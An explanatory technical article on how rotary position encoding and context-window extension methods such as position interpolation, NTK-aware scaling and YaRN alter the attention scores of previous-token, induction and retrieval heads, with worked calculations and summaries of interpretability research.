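# How extending a language model's context window changes what its attention heads do

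## Attention heads, rotary position encoding and the context window

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Each layer of the model contains a few dozen attention heads, parallel units that determine which earlier tokens are read and what is copied from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have assigned roles to many of these heads. For example, one head copies facts from the context, and another attends to the previous token. Much of this research used short texts. Developers usually train a model on short texts first and extend its context window afterwards.

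The software company JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 on sequences of 8,192 tokens and then extended its context window to 131,072 (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). It released the base models from both before and after the extension. Suppose a researcher finds a head in the earlier model that copies facts from the context, and labels it using texts of a few thousand tokens. The label might not hold when someone gives the later model 128,000 tokens of source code. The head is in the same place in the same layer, but the model has had roughly another 117 billion tokens of training, its encoding of position has changed in some layers, and the head may now have sixteen times as many tokens to attend to.

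### What an attention head computes

For every token the model keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates. A head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position $m$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $m$, and divides each result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query. These are the attention scores $s_{mn}$. The softmax function then turns them into weights that are positive and sum to one:

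$$\alpha_{mn} = \frac{e^{s_{mn}}}{\sum_{i \le m} e^{s_{mi}}}$$

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. The model multiplies this output by another matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at position $m$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while the values determine what it copies from them.

Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it. In practice, it then puts most of its weight on the first token of the text, which interpretability researchers call an attention sink. A token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If a head gives one token 90 percent of its attention in a text of 8,192 tokens, and all the other tokens are tied, the same lead in score gives that token only about 36 percent in a text of 131,072 tokens.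 A longer text can therefore weaken a head's focus on a token even if every score stays the same.

The attention scores described so far do not depend on word order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof that shuffling the input of plain attention shuffles the output in the same way and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Allowing tokens to attend only backwards provides some information about order, but most models also encode position explicitly.

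### Rotary position embedding

The usual way to do so is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE splits each query and key into $d/2$ pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotary pair $j$ turns by $\theta_j$ radians per token, where

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

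and $b$ is a constant, the RoPE base, which developers traditionally set to 10,000. With $d = 128$ there are 64 rotary pairs. The fastest turns by about 57 degrees per token and comes full circle every 6.3 tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for one turn.

The point of rotating both vectors is what happens to their dot product. RoPE turns a query at position $m$ by $m\theta_j$ and a key at position $n$ by $n\theta_j$, so the angle between the two arrows changes by $(m-n)\theta_j$. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Summing over the pairs gives the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

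$$s(m,n) = \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos\big((m-n)\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

Here $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. The absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance $m-n$. Each rotary pair contributes one wave that varies with distance, and the contents of the two tokens set its height and starting point.

This holds for a given query and key. The head computes both from hidden states that earlier layers have modified, so its behaviour can change even when its own matrices and rotation do not.

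### What goes wrong past the original window

A model's original window is the text length on which developers first trained it. Within that window, the fast rotary pairs make many full turns, and training exposes the model to every angle they can take. The slow pairs complete only part of a turn. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) puts the dividing line at the pair whose full turn takes as many tokens as the training texts contain, and argues that longer texts bring slower pairs to angles that training never covered.

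*CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 such pairs out of 64 in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with an original window of 8,192 tokens and a RoPE base of 500,000. Their formula implies that the slowest pair turns just over one degree across the entire original window. At a distance of 131,072 tokens it would turn about 18 degrees, and the model's queries and keys were not trained on rotations that large for this pair.

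A model's performance can collapse, rather than decline gradually, when a text exceeds its original context window. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, which has an original window of 2,048 tokens, on texts of 4,096 tokens and more. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, jumped from about 7 to over 1,000, roughly the level of an untrained model. They report that the model also fails to answer a question at position 3,000 from evidence at position 2,900, although a distance of 100 tokens is familiar to it. The distant tokens evidently disrupt the model's attention to the near ones.

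Their explanation is that a sum of many waves can stay small over the trained range and become very large outside it. When they fitted such sums to random points within 2,048 tokens, the curves stayed between about −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 beyond it. The coefficients came from this fitting rather than from a trained head, so the curves show that attention scores could grow this large, but not whether they do in a trained model.

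In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real attention heads, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with checks on two other models. They found that the queries and keys of a typical head form two tight clusters that point away from each other, so most dot products are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. This is higher than the negative scores of the other tokens, which makes the first token act as a sink. Past the original window, rotation spreads the two clusters until they overlap. Ordinary tokens then outscore the sink by accident, and a head that should be inactive starts copying irrelevant material. If this is right, long inputs could disrupt any head that relies on the sink to stay inactive, including heads that don't read over long distances.

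Unfamiliar angles may not be the only problem, though. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), each context length requires some minimum RoPE base, and a model whose base is too small can have low perplexity on long texts but still fail to retrieve information from them. Low perplexity after an extension is therefore weak evidence that the heads which copy facts still do so.

### Three kinds of head

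A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. In "The cat sat", it reads from "cat" while the model processes "sat". It is the standard example of a *positional head*, one whose attention depends mainly on the distance between tokens.

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the token that followed "cat" the first time, and makes the model more likely to write "sat" next. To make this possible, a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to the hidden state at "sat" the fact that "cat" came just before it. The induction head then matches its query for "cat" against that information. The induction head is therefore a *content-matching head*, one whose attention depends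 mainly on what the tokens are, but it relies on the previous-token head, which is positional.

A retrieval head attends to a needed token in the context while the model is writing that same token. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. The sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. As the model writes "sandwich" in its answer, a retrieval head attends most strongly to "sandwich" in the hidden sentence.

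### How researchers assign a role

The method that takes the least work is to look at where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues show the model a sequence of random tokens twice and score each head by how much it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. Wu and colleagues count how often the token a head attends to most is the one the model is writing. These scores measure where a head attends but not whether that affects the output, so Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

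Ablation tests what a head does by switching it off and observing what the model can no longer do. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, every model they tested scored below 50 on the hidden-sentence test. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. The models without their retrieval heads still wrote fluent sentences, but with the wrong content. For induction heads, the ablation evidence comes only from small models. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for nearly all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They had no ablations for their large models and call the evidence there mainly correlational; it also comes from contexts of 512 tokens.

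An ablation that does little harm is hard to interpret, since a head may look dispensable only because other heads do the same job. When Wu and colleagues switched off only some of the retrieval heads, the remaining heads still supplied part of the target sentence, so the model mentioned the sandwich but left out Dolores Park.

Activation patching is more specific. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a single fact, such as a sandwich in one and a swim in the other, and replaces a head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second. If the answer moves from the sandwich towards the swim, that head carries the fact. Researchers can also patch between two models, for instance from a model before extension into the same model after it. If the patch works, that is good evidence that the head still does the same job. If it fails, the head's function may have changed,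 or further training may have changed only how the rest of the network encodes information.

### How developers extend the window

Attention over long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers train on shorter texts first and extend the context window in a later stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recent practice, describes 4,000 to 8,000 tokens as typical of early training. According to Li, Ren and colleagues, developers usually extend the window by changing the RoPE frequencies to suit the new length, then continuing to train the model on long sequences. This further training is called long-context continued pretraining.

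Chen and colleagues tested training on longer texts and rescaling positions, both separately and together. Training LLaMA-7B on longer texts for more than 10,000 batches, with RoPE unchanged, extended its usable window from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. For rescaling, they used position interpolation, which divides every position by the extension factor $s$, the new window length over the old. Without further training, this gave a perplexity under 20 at 8,192 tokens, which is usable but well above the model's normal level of about 7. Rescaling followed by 1,000 training steps lowered it to 6.95 and worked for windows of up to 32,768 tokens.

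Two models reported in 2026 differ in how their developers adjusted RoPE and trained for longer contexts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained at 4,096 tokens and then extended to 32,000 and on to 128,000. The developers raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1 million at the first extension and kept it there for the second. They used about 220 billion training tokens in the 32,000-token stage alone. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension to 64,000 tokens that combined a RoPE base of 8 million with YaRN, a method that slows the rotary pairs that already turn slowly and leaves the fast ones unchanged. After the long-document stage, the developers added another to recover skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that can decline during the extension.

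In Mellum 2, JetBrains applied YaRN only to the one layer in four whose heads can attend to the whole text. In the other layers, heads can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and JetBrains left the rotation unchanged. Kojic and colleagues tested this recipe on RULER, a set of long-context tests. At 64,000 tokens it scored 0.64, compared with 0.52 for a higher RoPE base in every layer and 0.33 for unchanged RoPE. A formatting problem lowered all the scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. They attribute the lower score from raising the base in every layer to needless changes to short-range layers that already worked. This explanation is plausible, but they compared whole recipes and did not examine individual heads.

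Whether a head's label still holds after the context window is extended may depend on the head's layer. A head in one of Mellum 2's short-range layers keeps the same rotation and attends over the same distance as before, so only its weights and inputs can have changed. For a head in a full-attention layer, the rotation changes and the text gets longer as well. The extension took about 1 percent as much training as the model had already received, and RULER scores came within roughly a point of their final values after the first 30 billion tokens.

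Some developers have tried removing RoPE instead of rescaling it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares YaRN with removing RoPE during 100 billion tokens of long-context training. Both gave strong results, and removal did better at the longest lengths tested. Without RoPE, a head that had used rotation to find the previous token would have to find it another way or stop being a previous-token head.

### Four senses in which a role can survive

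"The label still holds" can mean at least four things:

1. **Same rank.** The head still scores highest on the test that earned it the label.
2. **Same pattern.** Given the same text, the head distributes its attention as it did before.
3. **Same effect.** Switching the head off costs the model the same ability, to the same degree.
4. **Same mechanism.** The head arrives at its attention by the same computation, on the same information from the same upstream heads.

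A head can keep its rank among the model's heads even when its attention pattern changes. The head from the earlier calculation, whose attention to the right token falls from 90 to 36 percent, may well remain the best retrieval head in the model. A score that counts only the most attended token would not register the fall. A head's effect can also change while its pattern stays the same. If further training teaches a second head to copy the same facts, ablating the first may do less harm even though it attends exactly as before.

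The hardest thing to establish is that a head still works by the same mechanism. After extension, an induction head might still attend from the second "cat" to "sat", and ablating it might reduce performance as much as before, even though a different head now supplies the information about what preceded "sat". An account based on the original pair of heads would then be wrong, although the induction head still behaves correctly. Detecting this requires intervening on the upstream heads, for example with activation patching. For many heads, there is no known original mechanism to compare against. In large models, for example, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

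Attention patterns before and after extension can also be compared only within the original window, because the original model breaks down on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, one can check whether a head's behavior matches its label, but not whether the head attends as it used to.

How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. An engineer who wants to save memory by removing most heads' access to distant tokens needs to know which heads the extended model depends on, but not how they work. Someone who uses a head's attention to judge whether an answer came from the document needs the attention pattern to hold at the context lengths actually used. Only someone who relies on a circuit traced head by head needs the mechanism to be the same after the extension.

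## How position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN alter a head's attention scores

Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN all change how fast the rotary pairs turn and leave the model's weights alone. Until someone trains the model further, their effect on a given query and key is a matter of algebra. Write $\Delta$ for the distance $m-n$ and $\theta'_j$ for the new speed of pair $j$. The score, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, becomes

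$$a'(\Delta) = \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos\big(\Delta\,\theta'_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

The waves keep the heights and starting angles the model learned, and only their speeds change. Slowing a pair by a factor $c$ stretches its wave by $c$, so the pair now contributes at distance $10c$ what it used to contribute at distance 10.

The example here is Llama 2, a Meta model whose heads have dimension 128, and so 64 rotary pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Its RoPE base is 10,000 and its original window is 4,096 tokens. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) extended that window by a factor of 32, to 131,072 tokens.

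### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues write position interpolation, the division of every position by $s$, as

$$f'(x, m) = f\!\left(x, \frac{mL}{L'}\right)$$

where $f$ is the rotation, $L$ the original window and $L'$ the new one. That is the same as setting $\theta'_j = \theta_j / s$ for every pair. (The current version of the YaRN paper prints the rule in one place as a multiplication by $s$, which is a slip; its appendix has the division.) The last position in the new window, 131,071, becomes 4,095.97, so no pair reaches an angle beyond the range that training covered.

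Position interpolation makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart because it slows every pair by a factor of 32, including the pairs a head needs for this. For example, a previous-token head might use only the fastest pair, with a starting angle that makes its score $\cos(\Delta - 1)$ at distance $\Delta$. Without scaling, the previous token scores 1.00, while the current token and the one two back both score 0.54. Under position interpolation, the score becomes $\cos(\Delta/32 - 1)$, and distances 0, 1 and 2 score 0.540, 0.566 and 0.592. The peak moves to distance 32, so the head no longer favours the previous token, even though its weights are unchanged.

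The toy head, with its single pair, is a poor previous-token head even before scaling, because its wave repeats every 6.28 tokens. The token 7 back scores 0.96 and the one 45 back scores 0.9998. A real head needs several pairs whose waves peak together at distance 1 and not elsewhere. In *AdaRoPE* (2026), a trained model used a whole band of fast pairs when its target window was one token wide, and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) likewise finds fast pairs prominent in a Llama model's previous-token heads. Extra pairs don't protect against position interpolation, though, because it stretches all their waves equally and so moves the shared peak to distance 32.

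The same is true for heads of any complexity. Chen and colleagues prove that between two neighbouring whole-number distances, a head's score stays close to the straight line joining its scores at those distances. They use this to show that interpolated scores can't explode as unscaled ones can, with an upper bound about 600 times smaller than the bound for unscaled RoPE. But this is a problem for a previous-token head. All the distances from 0 to 32 now fall between the old distances 0 and 1, so the head's score rises gradually over 32 tokens from its old value at the current token to its old value at the previous token.

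Further training can move the peak back to distance 1 by adjusting the head's matrices so that the starting angle changes from $-1$ to $-1/32$. Sharpness is harder to recover. The curve is then $\cos((\Delta-1)/32)$, on which distances 0 and 2 score 0.9995, and the head would need an amplitude about 940 times larger to regain its old lead over them. It would more plausibly learn to use other pairs, or some other cue to which token came last. Still, no pair now turns by more than 1/32 of a radian per token, so nearby distances are harder for every head in the model to tell apart.

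Models seem to perform almost as well after interpolation, at least on average. After 1,000 training steps, LLaMA-7B extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 7.23 on texts of 2,048 tokens, compared with 7.20 for the original model. Chen and colleagues expected performance to drop somewhat on texts that fit the original window, because interpolation squeezes that window into a much narrower range of positions. Peng and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, attributed the drop to confusion about the order of nearby tokens. They offered this as a hypothesis and didn't test it on individual heads, but it is what one would expect from the toy example.

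### Raising the RoPE base

NTK-aware scaling, which first appeared in a Reddit post and which Peng and colleagues later wrote up, spreads the slowing unevenly. Its name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. In this theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail from a low-dimensional input, such as the single number that gives a token's position, unless its encoding contains high frequencies. Position interpolation removes the high frequencies. NTK-aware scaling keeps them by replacing the base $b$ with a larger one:

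$$b' = b \cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}, \qquad \theta'_j = b'^{-2j/d} = \theta_j \, s^{-2j/(d-2)}$$

The exponent follows from requiring the slowest pair, $j = d/2 - 1$, to slow by exactly $s$, as it does under position interpolation. Setting $b'^{(d-2)/d} = s \cdot b^{(d-2)/d}$ and solving for $b'$ gives the formula. In the example, the base rises from 10,000 to about 338,000.

The fastest pair turns by $b^0 = 1$ radian per token whatever the base, so the toy head keeps its scores of 0.54, 1.00 and 0.54. A previous-token head that also uses slower pairs keeps almost the same scores. Its slower pairs, which were tuned to distance 1, now peak a little further back, at 1.7 tokens for pair 10 and 3 for pair 20, but their waves are so wide that none loses more than 1 percent of its height at distance 1.

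NTK-aware scaling slows only the slowest pair by the full factor of 32. Pair 55, for example, slows by about 21. It turned through 86 degrees in the original window and reaches 133 degrees at the end of the new one, so the angles past 86 degrees are new to the model. Peng and colleagues say this is why NTK-aware scaling does worse than position interpolation after fine-tuning, and why developers have to set $s$ higher than the extension they want. Without fine-tuning, NTK-aware scaling has the lower perplexity on long texts, according to EleutherAI's blog post on YaRN. The two results would fit together if position interpolation mostly damages short-range heads, which training can repair, while a modest increase in the base leaves those heads intact but exposes others to new angles. Perplexity alone isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

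Developers often deal with the unfamiliar angles by raising the base above the formula's value. In the example, the base would have to be about 1.2 million for every pair that never completed a turn to stay within its trained range. A.X K2 uses 1 million for an extension of similar size. According to Li's survey, Qwen2, an Alibaba model, went from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with a base of 1 million. The formula at head dimension 128 would have given about 83,000. But a higher base also slows the middle pairs more. At 1.2 million, pair 20 slows by a factor of 4.5 instead of 3. Peng and colleagues complain that there is no good way to calculate the best base in advance, so developers have to find it by trial.

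### YaRN's three groups of rotary pairs

YaRN drops the single formula for all pairs and asks of each one how many full turns it made within the original window. Peng and colleagues call this number $r_j = L\theta_j / 2\pi$ and set

$$\theta'_j = \big(1 - \gamma(r_j)\big)\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma(r_j)\,\theta_j$$

$$\gamma(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & r < \alpha \\ \dfrac{r-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha} & \alpha \le r \le \beta \\ 1 & r > \beta \end{cases}$$

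For Llama models, the YaRN paper recommends $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$. (The extension factor in the example is also 32, but this is a coincidence.) A pair that made more than 32 turns keeps its speed, one that never completed a turn slows by the full factor $s$, and those in between slow by an intermediate amount. This part of the method is called NTK-by-parts, and YaRN adds an adjustment of the softmax to it.

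In the example, pairs 0 to 20 stay as they were, pairs 21 to 45 get the mixture and pairs 46 to 63 slow by 32. The last group matches a calculation for Llama 2 that Li reports, in which 36 of the 128 coordinates, or 18 pairs, never complete a turn in training. The formulas give these slowdowns for a few of the pairs:

| Rotary pair | Tokens per full turn before scaling | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
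|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 26 | 32 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 112 | 32 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 32 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 1,987 | 32 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 32 | 12.6 | 32 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

YaRN lowers the frequencies of pairs 1 to 33 less than NTK-aware scaling does, and those of pairs 34 to 62 more. Under YaRN, the toy previous-token head's scores stay the same, as do those of any positional head that uses only pairs 0 to 20, whose waves repeat within 128 tokens.

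Peng and colleagues have a second reason for treating the slow pairs separately, which is that these pairs can encode absolute position. A pair that never completes a turn has a different angle for every distance in the original window, so a head can use the distance from the first token to determine any other token's position. Fast pairs can't provide this because their angles repeat. Slowing the last group by a factor of 32 removes the unfamiliar angles but also changes which position each angle corresponds to. A token at position 4,000 now has the slow-pair angles that a token at position 125 had before, so a head that had learned to act only late in a text would act at the wrong positions.

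They also compared the methods on short-text tests, after using each to extend LLaMA-7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with 400 training steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 77.8 for the original model to 70.2 with position interpolation, 73.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 76.6 with NTK-by-parts. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, it fell from 35.7 to 25.9 with position interpolation (barely above guessing), 27.7 with NTK-aware scaling and 32.7 with NTK-by-parts. Training on books may explain part of every loss, but all the methods used the same data. The model did better on short texts when the method slowed the fast pairs less. This indirectly supports what the algebra implies about short-range heads, and it shows that 400 steps did not repair all the damage from position interpolation at this extension factor.

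### What slower rotation does to content matching

A content-matching head needs a score that changes little with distance, and the slow pairs suit this best. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) argues this from the score formula. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) supports it with an experiment in which zeroing the retrieval heads' slow pairs made recall collapse.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to the 18 slowest pairs of the example, and a match between query and key lines up all the arrows at distance zero, for a score of 1. In the original model, the same match scores 0.95 at 500 tokens back and 0.44 at 2,000, because the faster pairs in the group have turned past a right angle by 2,000 tokens. After YaRN or position interpolation, the match scores above 0.999 at both distances, and its score doesn't fall to 0.44 until 64,000 tokens.

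The rescaled head can reach much further, but it is less able to favour recent tokens. If the same name occurs twice in a text, 500 and 2,000 tokens back, the original head scores the recent occurrence clearly higher, while the rescaled head scores both about the same. This makes no difference to a retrieval head that copies a fact stated once. It could matter to a head that has to find the latest value of a variable in a program, because the older value matches equally well in content but is the wrong answer. The head could still use the faster pairs to favour the recent value, but only if it has learned to put weight on them. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that the heads in Google's Gemma 7B rely mainly on slower pairs, with some exceptions.

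NTK-aware scaling has the same effect, but weaker. Pair 46 slows by a factor of 12.6 instead of 32, so more of the old preference for recent matches remains and the head's reach grows less.

Peng and colleagues describe the change as all tokens moving closer to each other, since the dot product of two matching vectors is larger when the rotation between them is smaller. This is true of matching vectors, but vectors that point in opposite directions at distance zero also stay opposed over longer distances than before. Within the original window, the slowly rotating part of the score therefore depends more on content and less on distance.

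### Dilution

The loss of focus in longer texts, or dilution, needs no change in rotation. Suppose the score of the token a head should read is 10 above the scores of $n$ other tokens, which are all equal. The softmax gives that token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}$$

which is 84 percent for $n = 4{,}096$ and 14 percent for $n = 131{,}072$. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, calls the effect attention fading. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames it for failures to find the right document among a million tokens. It can combine with a loss of contrast between the scores themselves, which is a separate problem, and *SharpDraft* (2026) analyses the two effects separately for that reason.

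YaRN counters the fading by sharpening. It divides all scores by a constant $t$ before the softmax, chosen so that

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{t}} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$$

The formula uses a square root because the software multiplies both the query and the key by this number, which multiplies their dot product, the score, by the number squared. For $s = 32$, the number is about 1.35 and its square is about 1.81. The lead of 10 becomes 18.1, and the target's weight at 131,072 tokens rises from 14 to 99.8 percent.

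This more than restores the original 84 percent, which required the lead to grow by only $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. A head therefore needs a sharpening factor of $1 + \ln(s)/g$, where $g$ is its original lead. A head with a lead of 10 needs a factor of 1.35, one with a lead of about 4.3 needs YaRN's 1.81, and one with a smaller lead needs more than YaRN provides, so no single constant suits every head. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove a general version of this, in which the right amount of sharpening depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. Too little sharpening leaves the leading tokens unseparated, and too much makes attention collapse onto a few. They also show that published rules for how sharpening should grow with text length $n$, which range from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to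 $(\log n)^2$, each follow from a different assumption about the competitors.

Peng and colleagues found YaRN's formula by experiment rather than by such a derivation. They tried different values of $t$ on four LLaMA models that they had rescaled but not trained further, and fitted a curve to the values with the lowest perplexity. They then extended the smallest model by a factor of 8, tested it on 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, and found that the best value was much the same across documents and across positions within them. The consistency across positions is a little surprising if sharpening only makes up for dilution. The first 2,048 tokens of each document fit in that model's original window, where no head has more competitors than before, so one would expect no benefit from sharpening there. Perhaps sharpening also offsets a loss of contrast caused by the slower rotation. The constant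 evidently depends on the model, since EleutherAI's blog reports a lower coefficient for Mistral-7B, 0.07 instead of 0.1, which at $s = 32$ would make the overall factor 1.54.

### Sharpening where no head needs it

The extension factor is usually fixed when someone loads the model. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, takes the factor as a set-up argument in its YaRN code, *yarn scaling rope*. A prompt of 200 tokens then gets the same slowed rotation and the same sharpening as one of 100,000. At 4,096 tokens, the head in the dilution example had 84 percent of its attention on the target and no dilution to correct. Sharpening by a factor of 1.81 raises this to 99.99 percent.

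NTK-by-parts and YaRN differ only in the sharpening, so Peng and colleagues' short-text results allow a direct comparison of the model with and without it. The extended LLaMA-7B scored 30.0 on MMLU with sharpening and 32.7 without, but on HellaSwag it scored 77.2 with sharpening and 76.6 without. One training run for each method is too little to say whether sharpening harms performance on short texts overall, but it does change what the model does with them.

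One remedy, which Peng and colleagues call dynamic scaling, is to recompute $s$ for each text as $\max(1, \ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is its current length. Texts within the original window then get no rescaling, and every head behaves as in the original model, provided the model has had no further training. As a text grows beyond that window, every token's rotation changes, so software that caches keys has to store them unrotated. The distances at which a head attends most strongly can also change while the model is generating text.

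Another method is to scale the scores in proportion to the logarithm of the actual number of tokens, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* does in one of its models. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens then multiplies the scores by 17/12, or about 1.42. That would give the target in the example 92 percent of the attention, and a text of the original length would get no extra sharpening.

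Neither remedy helps a head that attends broadly, for instance to average over a paragraph. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token normally gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. Sharpening by a factor of 1.81 raises this to 6.1 times. If a head's scores over 4,096 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its attention is spread over the equivalent of about 1,500 equally weighted tokens. Sharpening cuts this to about 150, so the head's output averages over about a tenth as much text.

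Sharpening attention scores can also make a model worse if it has had no chance to adapt. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), lowering the softmax temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same as multiplying its scores, made its answers worse for every mixture of easy and hard distracting passages. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to work with unsharpened scores. Peng and colleagues found gains without any training, but they had just altered their models' rotation and were using texts longer than those models had ever handled, so sharpening had a disturbance to offset that was absent in Llama-3.1.

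### What the algebra predicts for each kind of head

Previous-token heads should fail under position interpolation until training repairs them, but should keep working under NTK-aware scaling and YaRN. Positional heads that look further back are more easily disrupted. A head that uses pairs near pair 20 to find tokens 50 places back keeps its target under YaRN, but NTK-aware scaling moves that pair's peak to about 150. A head that prefers tokens around 1,000 places back would have to use pairs near pair 40, whose peak moves to about 9,000 under NTK-aware scaling, 15,500 under YaRN and 32,000 under position interpolation.

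An *induction head* can match content under slower rotation, but it depends on a previous-token head, which position interpolation disrupts. In a text shorter than 32 tokens, the toy previous-token head gives higher scores to tokens further back, so at "sat" it would copy information about the start of the text instead of "cat". The induction head would then have no match for "cat", and a researcher who measured only that head would wrongly conclude that it had broken. Under YaRN both heads should keep working within the original window.

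*Retrieval heads* should still attend to their target tokens under all three methods, and at longer distances than before, with less preference for recent matches. But the target's share of attention can shrink as other tokens take more of it (dilution), and a score based only on the most attended token does not detect this.

The same calculation applies to heads that stay inactive by attending to the first token, with that token as the target. Dilution should shift some of their attention to ordinary tokens in long texts, and YaRN's sharpening should make them even less active than before in short ones.

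These predictions assume that the queries and keys stay the same, which is strictly true only in the first layer. Training also changes the weights, and the amount of training varies widely. Peng and colleagues used 600 steps to extend Llama 2 by a factor of 32, while DeepSeek-V3 had two stages of 60 billion tokens each, according to Mo and colleagues. Training can easily reverse some of the predicted changes. For example, if a head should attend broadly, dividing its query matrix by 1.81 exactly cancels YaRN's sharpening. Training has no similarly simple way to restore a previous-token head under position interpolation, because no head in the model still has the fast rotation it relied on.

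## Which rotary frequencies different kinds of head rely on

Rescaling affects a head differently depending on which rotary pairs the head uses. Several research groups have measured which pairs heads use, but almost always in only one version of a model, not both before and after extension.

### Measuring how much a head uses each pair

A rotary pair can contribute at most $|q_j|\,|k_j|$ to a score, the product of the lengths of its query and key vectors. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* uses these lengths to measure how much Gemma 7B relies on each of the 128 rotary pairs in its heads. The paper averages the lengths for each pair over ten Shakespeare quotations, first by layer and then by head.

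In every layer, the slowest pairs had the longest arrows on average. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern, so the preference probably comes from the rotation. Fast pairs had long arrows mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for using fast pairs. One attends from each token to itself, and the other is a previous-token head. Heavy use of the fastest pairs was a reliable sign of a positional head elsewhere in the model too, and the researchers report consistent results for Llama-3.1-8B.

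But arrow length is only an upper limit on a pair's influence. The softmax depends on differences between scores, so a slow pair with long arrows has no effect on attention if it adds the same amount to every token's score. The averages may therefore overstate how much heads depend on their slow pairs.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

The Gemma researchers also show how to build a previous-token head. Every token gets the same key, and the query is a copy of that key, rotated in each pair of dimensions so that RoPE aligns the two exactly at distance 1. Scaling up these vectors can then make the attention arbitrarily sharp for any chosen maximum text length. The fast pairs contribute most to this sharpness because they lose alignment soonest. The fastest is off by a radian after one more token, while the slowest takes about 10,000 tokens to drift that far. The researchers prove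 that a head without positional encoding can't do this because it can't tell two copies of the same token apart.

Real heads come close to this recipe. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct that attend mostly at one fixed distance, which shows up as a diagonal line in a map of the attention weights. Before rotation, such a head's queries all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the tokens are, and so do its keys. The researchers trace this to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, which lie close to a cone. The head's matrices project the embeddings onto the cone's axis, which removes most of the differences between tokens.

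The heights and starting angles of the waves are then almost the same for every token, so a single curve describes the head's score at each distance on any text. The curve peaks where the waves of the fast and medium pairs crest together, and the slow pairs contribute little. As expected, the heads kept their patterns when Cheng and colleagues fed the models random tokens. Because the waves vary so little between tokens, the toy calculations for a previous-token head under rescaling should also apply quite directly to real ones. The preferred distance varies a lot between heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some attend 0, 1 or 2 tokens back, and others more than 500.

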